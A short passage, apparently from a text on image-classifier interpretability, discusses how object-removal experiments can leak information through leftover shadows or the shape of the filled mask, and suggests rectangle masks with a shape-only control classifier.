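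The result in the sixth row could come from a shadow left on the table after the object was removed, or from the shape of the filled area. Rong and colleagues recommend filling deleted areas so that a classifier can't easily infer the mask from the filled image. The experimenter can replace a rectangle around the object instead of following its outline, then train a classifier on the rectangle's size and shape alone. If that classifier predicts the category, the experimenter should compare only images with similar rectangles before interpreting the object-removed readout.
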